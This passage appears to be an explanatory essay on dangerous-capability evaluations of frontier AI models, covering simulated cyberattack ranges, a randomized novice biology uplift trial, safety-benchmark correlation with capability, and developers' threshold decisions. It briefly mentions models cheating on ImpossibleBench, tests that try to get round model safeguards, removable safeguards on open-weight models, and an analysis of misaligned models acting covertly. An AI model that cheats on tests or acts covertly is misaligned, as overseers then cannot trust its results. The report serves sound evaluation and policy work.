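| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
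| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |

The average rose by six steps from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which looks gradual, but full completions went from none to three. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's average.

Full completions matter more when an attacker gains nothing until the end, but the average number of steps completed can give an earlier warning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the same simulation by nine milestones instead of 32 steps, which makes the partial credit coarser.

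Ten attempts don't measure a completion rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%, and zero successes in ten are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. The newer Mythos Preview may well be better than GPT-5.5, but the difference between six successes and three could also be due to chance.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85.

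This calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences, which is true only in the simulation. The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks common defensive software. The agent starts with access to the network and is not penalized for setting off security alerts. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, it would get through all 32 steps undetected 19% of the time, and a 30% completion rate would fall to about 6%. The true chance of detection could be much higher or lower.

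AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to cyber tests.

The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a simulation aimed at industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary computer network, so the result was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version then finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so the first result was not a lasting limit on the model. AISI also notes that when a model stalls, the step counts don't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

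### A harder network and the same missing defenders

AISI has since built a much better protected network called Zero Energy, with no route planted for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The agents received only a goal and worked out new techniques for reaching it, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations. The network took AISI five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

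*The Jakarta Post's OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable with respect to elicitation, since a better harness, a larger budget or a human helper could all improve the results. It is less convincing with respect to the difficulty of real targets, because Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody responding to the attack, AISI had to switch off one security feature for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than intended.

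In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own.

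The risk from a model with a given score depends on how well companies are defended and on who has the model. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it. The risk can therefore rise sharply when an ability reaches open models, even though the highest score of any model hasn't changed.

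### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By 2025, frontier models were outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory procedures, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. The worry was that they would help untrained people produce dangerous viruses. A test of the model alone doesn't measure how well a person could do the laboratory work with its help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) directly tested how access to LLMs affects novices' laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models. Over eight weeks, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour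 sessions and work, without being taught how, through five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with access to the models (5.2%) and five without access (6.6%) completed all three.

Nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with the models. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

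In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with access to the AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate disadvantage, though the probability of some gain is 85.5% under the statistical model.

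Participants with the models were also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Anyone who misses an early step also misses the later ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

This is a small benefit compared with the same generation of models' scores on written tests, and the trial used models chosen for their strong scores on such tests. One likely reason is that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA.

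Some skills are also hard to convey in writing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Of the participants with access to the models, 40% never uploaded an image, so better training in how to use the models might have produced a larger effect.

The summary of AISI's work in *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* is more alarming. It reports that AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. The first claim agrees with Hong and colleagues on benchmarks. The second is stronger than their main result but compatible with the upper part of their interval.

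The trial shouldn't reassure anyone about current models, which are more than a year newer than those tested. Its results for novices also don't show how much a trained biologist would gain, and Hong and colleagues say their estimate may not be suitable as a worst case. However, the trial could also overstate the risk, because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

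Planning trials fall between written tests and laboratory work. *Future of Life Institute's Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric. Because the trial compares people with and without the model, it measures p₁ − p₀ instead of p₁ alone. But it measures this difference for written plans, and the laboratory trial suggests that good written advice doesn't reliably lead to success in the laboratory.

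### Safety scores that rise with capability

Neither a high capability score nor a high safety score proves how dangerous a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024) gave one reason to doubt safety scores. It calculated the correlation between dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks and their general capability, meaning abilities such as knowledge and reasoning. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore make a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

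The calculation treats each model as one point, with capability on one axis and the safety score on the other. The correlation is

r = cov(C, S) / (s_C × s_S),

where cov(C, S) measures how far the capability scores C and safety scores S rise and fall together, and s_C and s_S are their standard deviations. An r of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 that there is no linear relationship, and −1 that they lie on a falling line. If r is 0.9, a straight line through the capability scores accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in the safety scores. Someone who already knew how capable the models were would then learn fairly little from the safety benchmark.

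A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. More capable models may be safer in some ways, for instance by understanding instructions better. *Safetywashing* proposes that safety research concentrate on goals that researchers can separate empirically from general capability. This is a sensible way to identify progress that wouldn't happen anyway, but it would be a poor definition of safety, since users benefit from fewer accidents even when greater capability is the reason. For tests of dangerous capabilities, a high correlation is expected.

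Later work supports the original concern for only some benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that a social bias benchmark ranks models much as reasoning tests do, which fits the concern. Cheating rates, however, rose with capability on *ImpossibleBench* but not clearly in AISI's cyber tests. A correlation from 2024 may therefore not hold for these newer tests, and may even reverse.

### Two kinds of threshold decision

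Developers use capability scores to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached it.

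OpenAI's evidence included Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But success with known flaws can't show that a model meets a definition based on unknown ones, so OpenAI also relied on expert-led assessments. In these, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It isn't clear how much the experts guided the model, which matters because the definition excludes human help.

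Results from outside tests are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, covers 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so whether Astra meets the definition depends partly on what counts as "hardened". The Zero Energy result, which came three months after the decision, supports OpenAI's judgment on the second condition, although there were no defenders.

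Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons work similarly. CB-1 covers help with producing known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with producing new ones. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the very rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

Anthropic has long relied on more than written tests for such decisions. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 also reports planning trials and sessions in which experts probed the model. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model gave enough help to require the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3, so it applied them. Claude Opus 4 was later one of the models in the novice trial. The modest benefit in that trial doesn't show that the decision was wrong, because being unable to rule out such help is deliberately a much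 lower standard of proof than showing that the model helps.

The CB-2 decision is harder to support because it depends on showing that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI could establish much of its case with a few working attacks, but Anthropic has to show that nobody with the right skills could get the necessary help from the model. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mainly on people who worked with the model and found its strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three had found the model inadequate, more than half of comparable experts might have disagreed. Elicitation is also a concern, because in one automated test of biological design the model could use only a million tokens, a hundredth of what AISI allowed for The Last Ones.

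The risk of releasing a model depends on access and safeguards as well as on whether it reaches a capability threshold. When OpenAI released Astra, it initially restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group. In tests that tried to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through. A criminal without special access might therefore find Astra less useful than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra is more capable.

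Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also separates ability from risk. The first of the eight claims in its argument about misaligned models is that the models probably don't have strong abilities to act covertly. Most of the others concern the models' propensities and the measures that would limit any harm. The report also records a change to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model that Anthropic placed below the old threshold might not be below the new one, even with the same scores.
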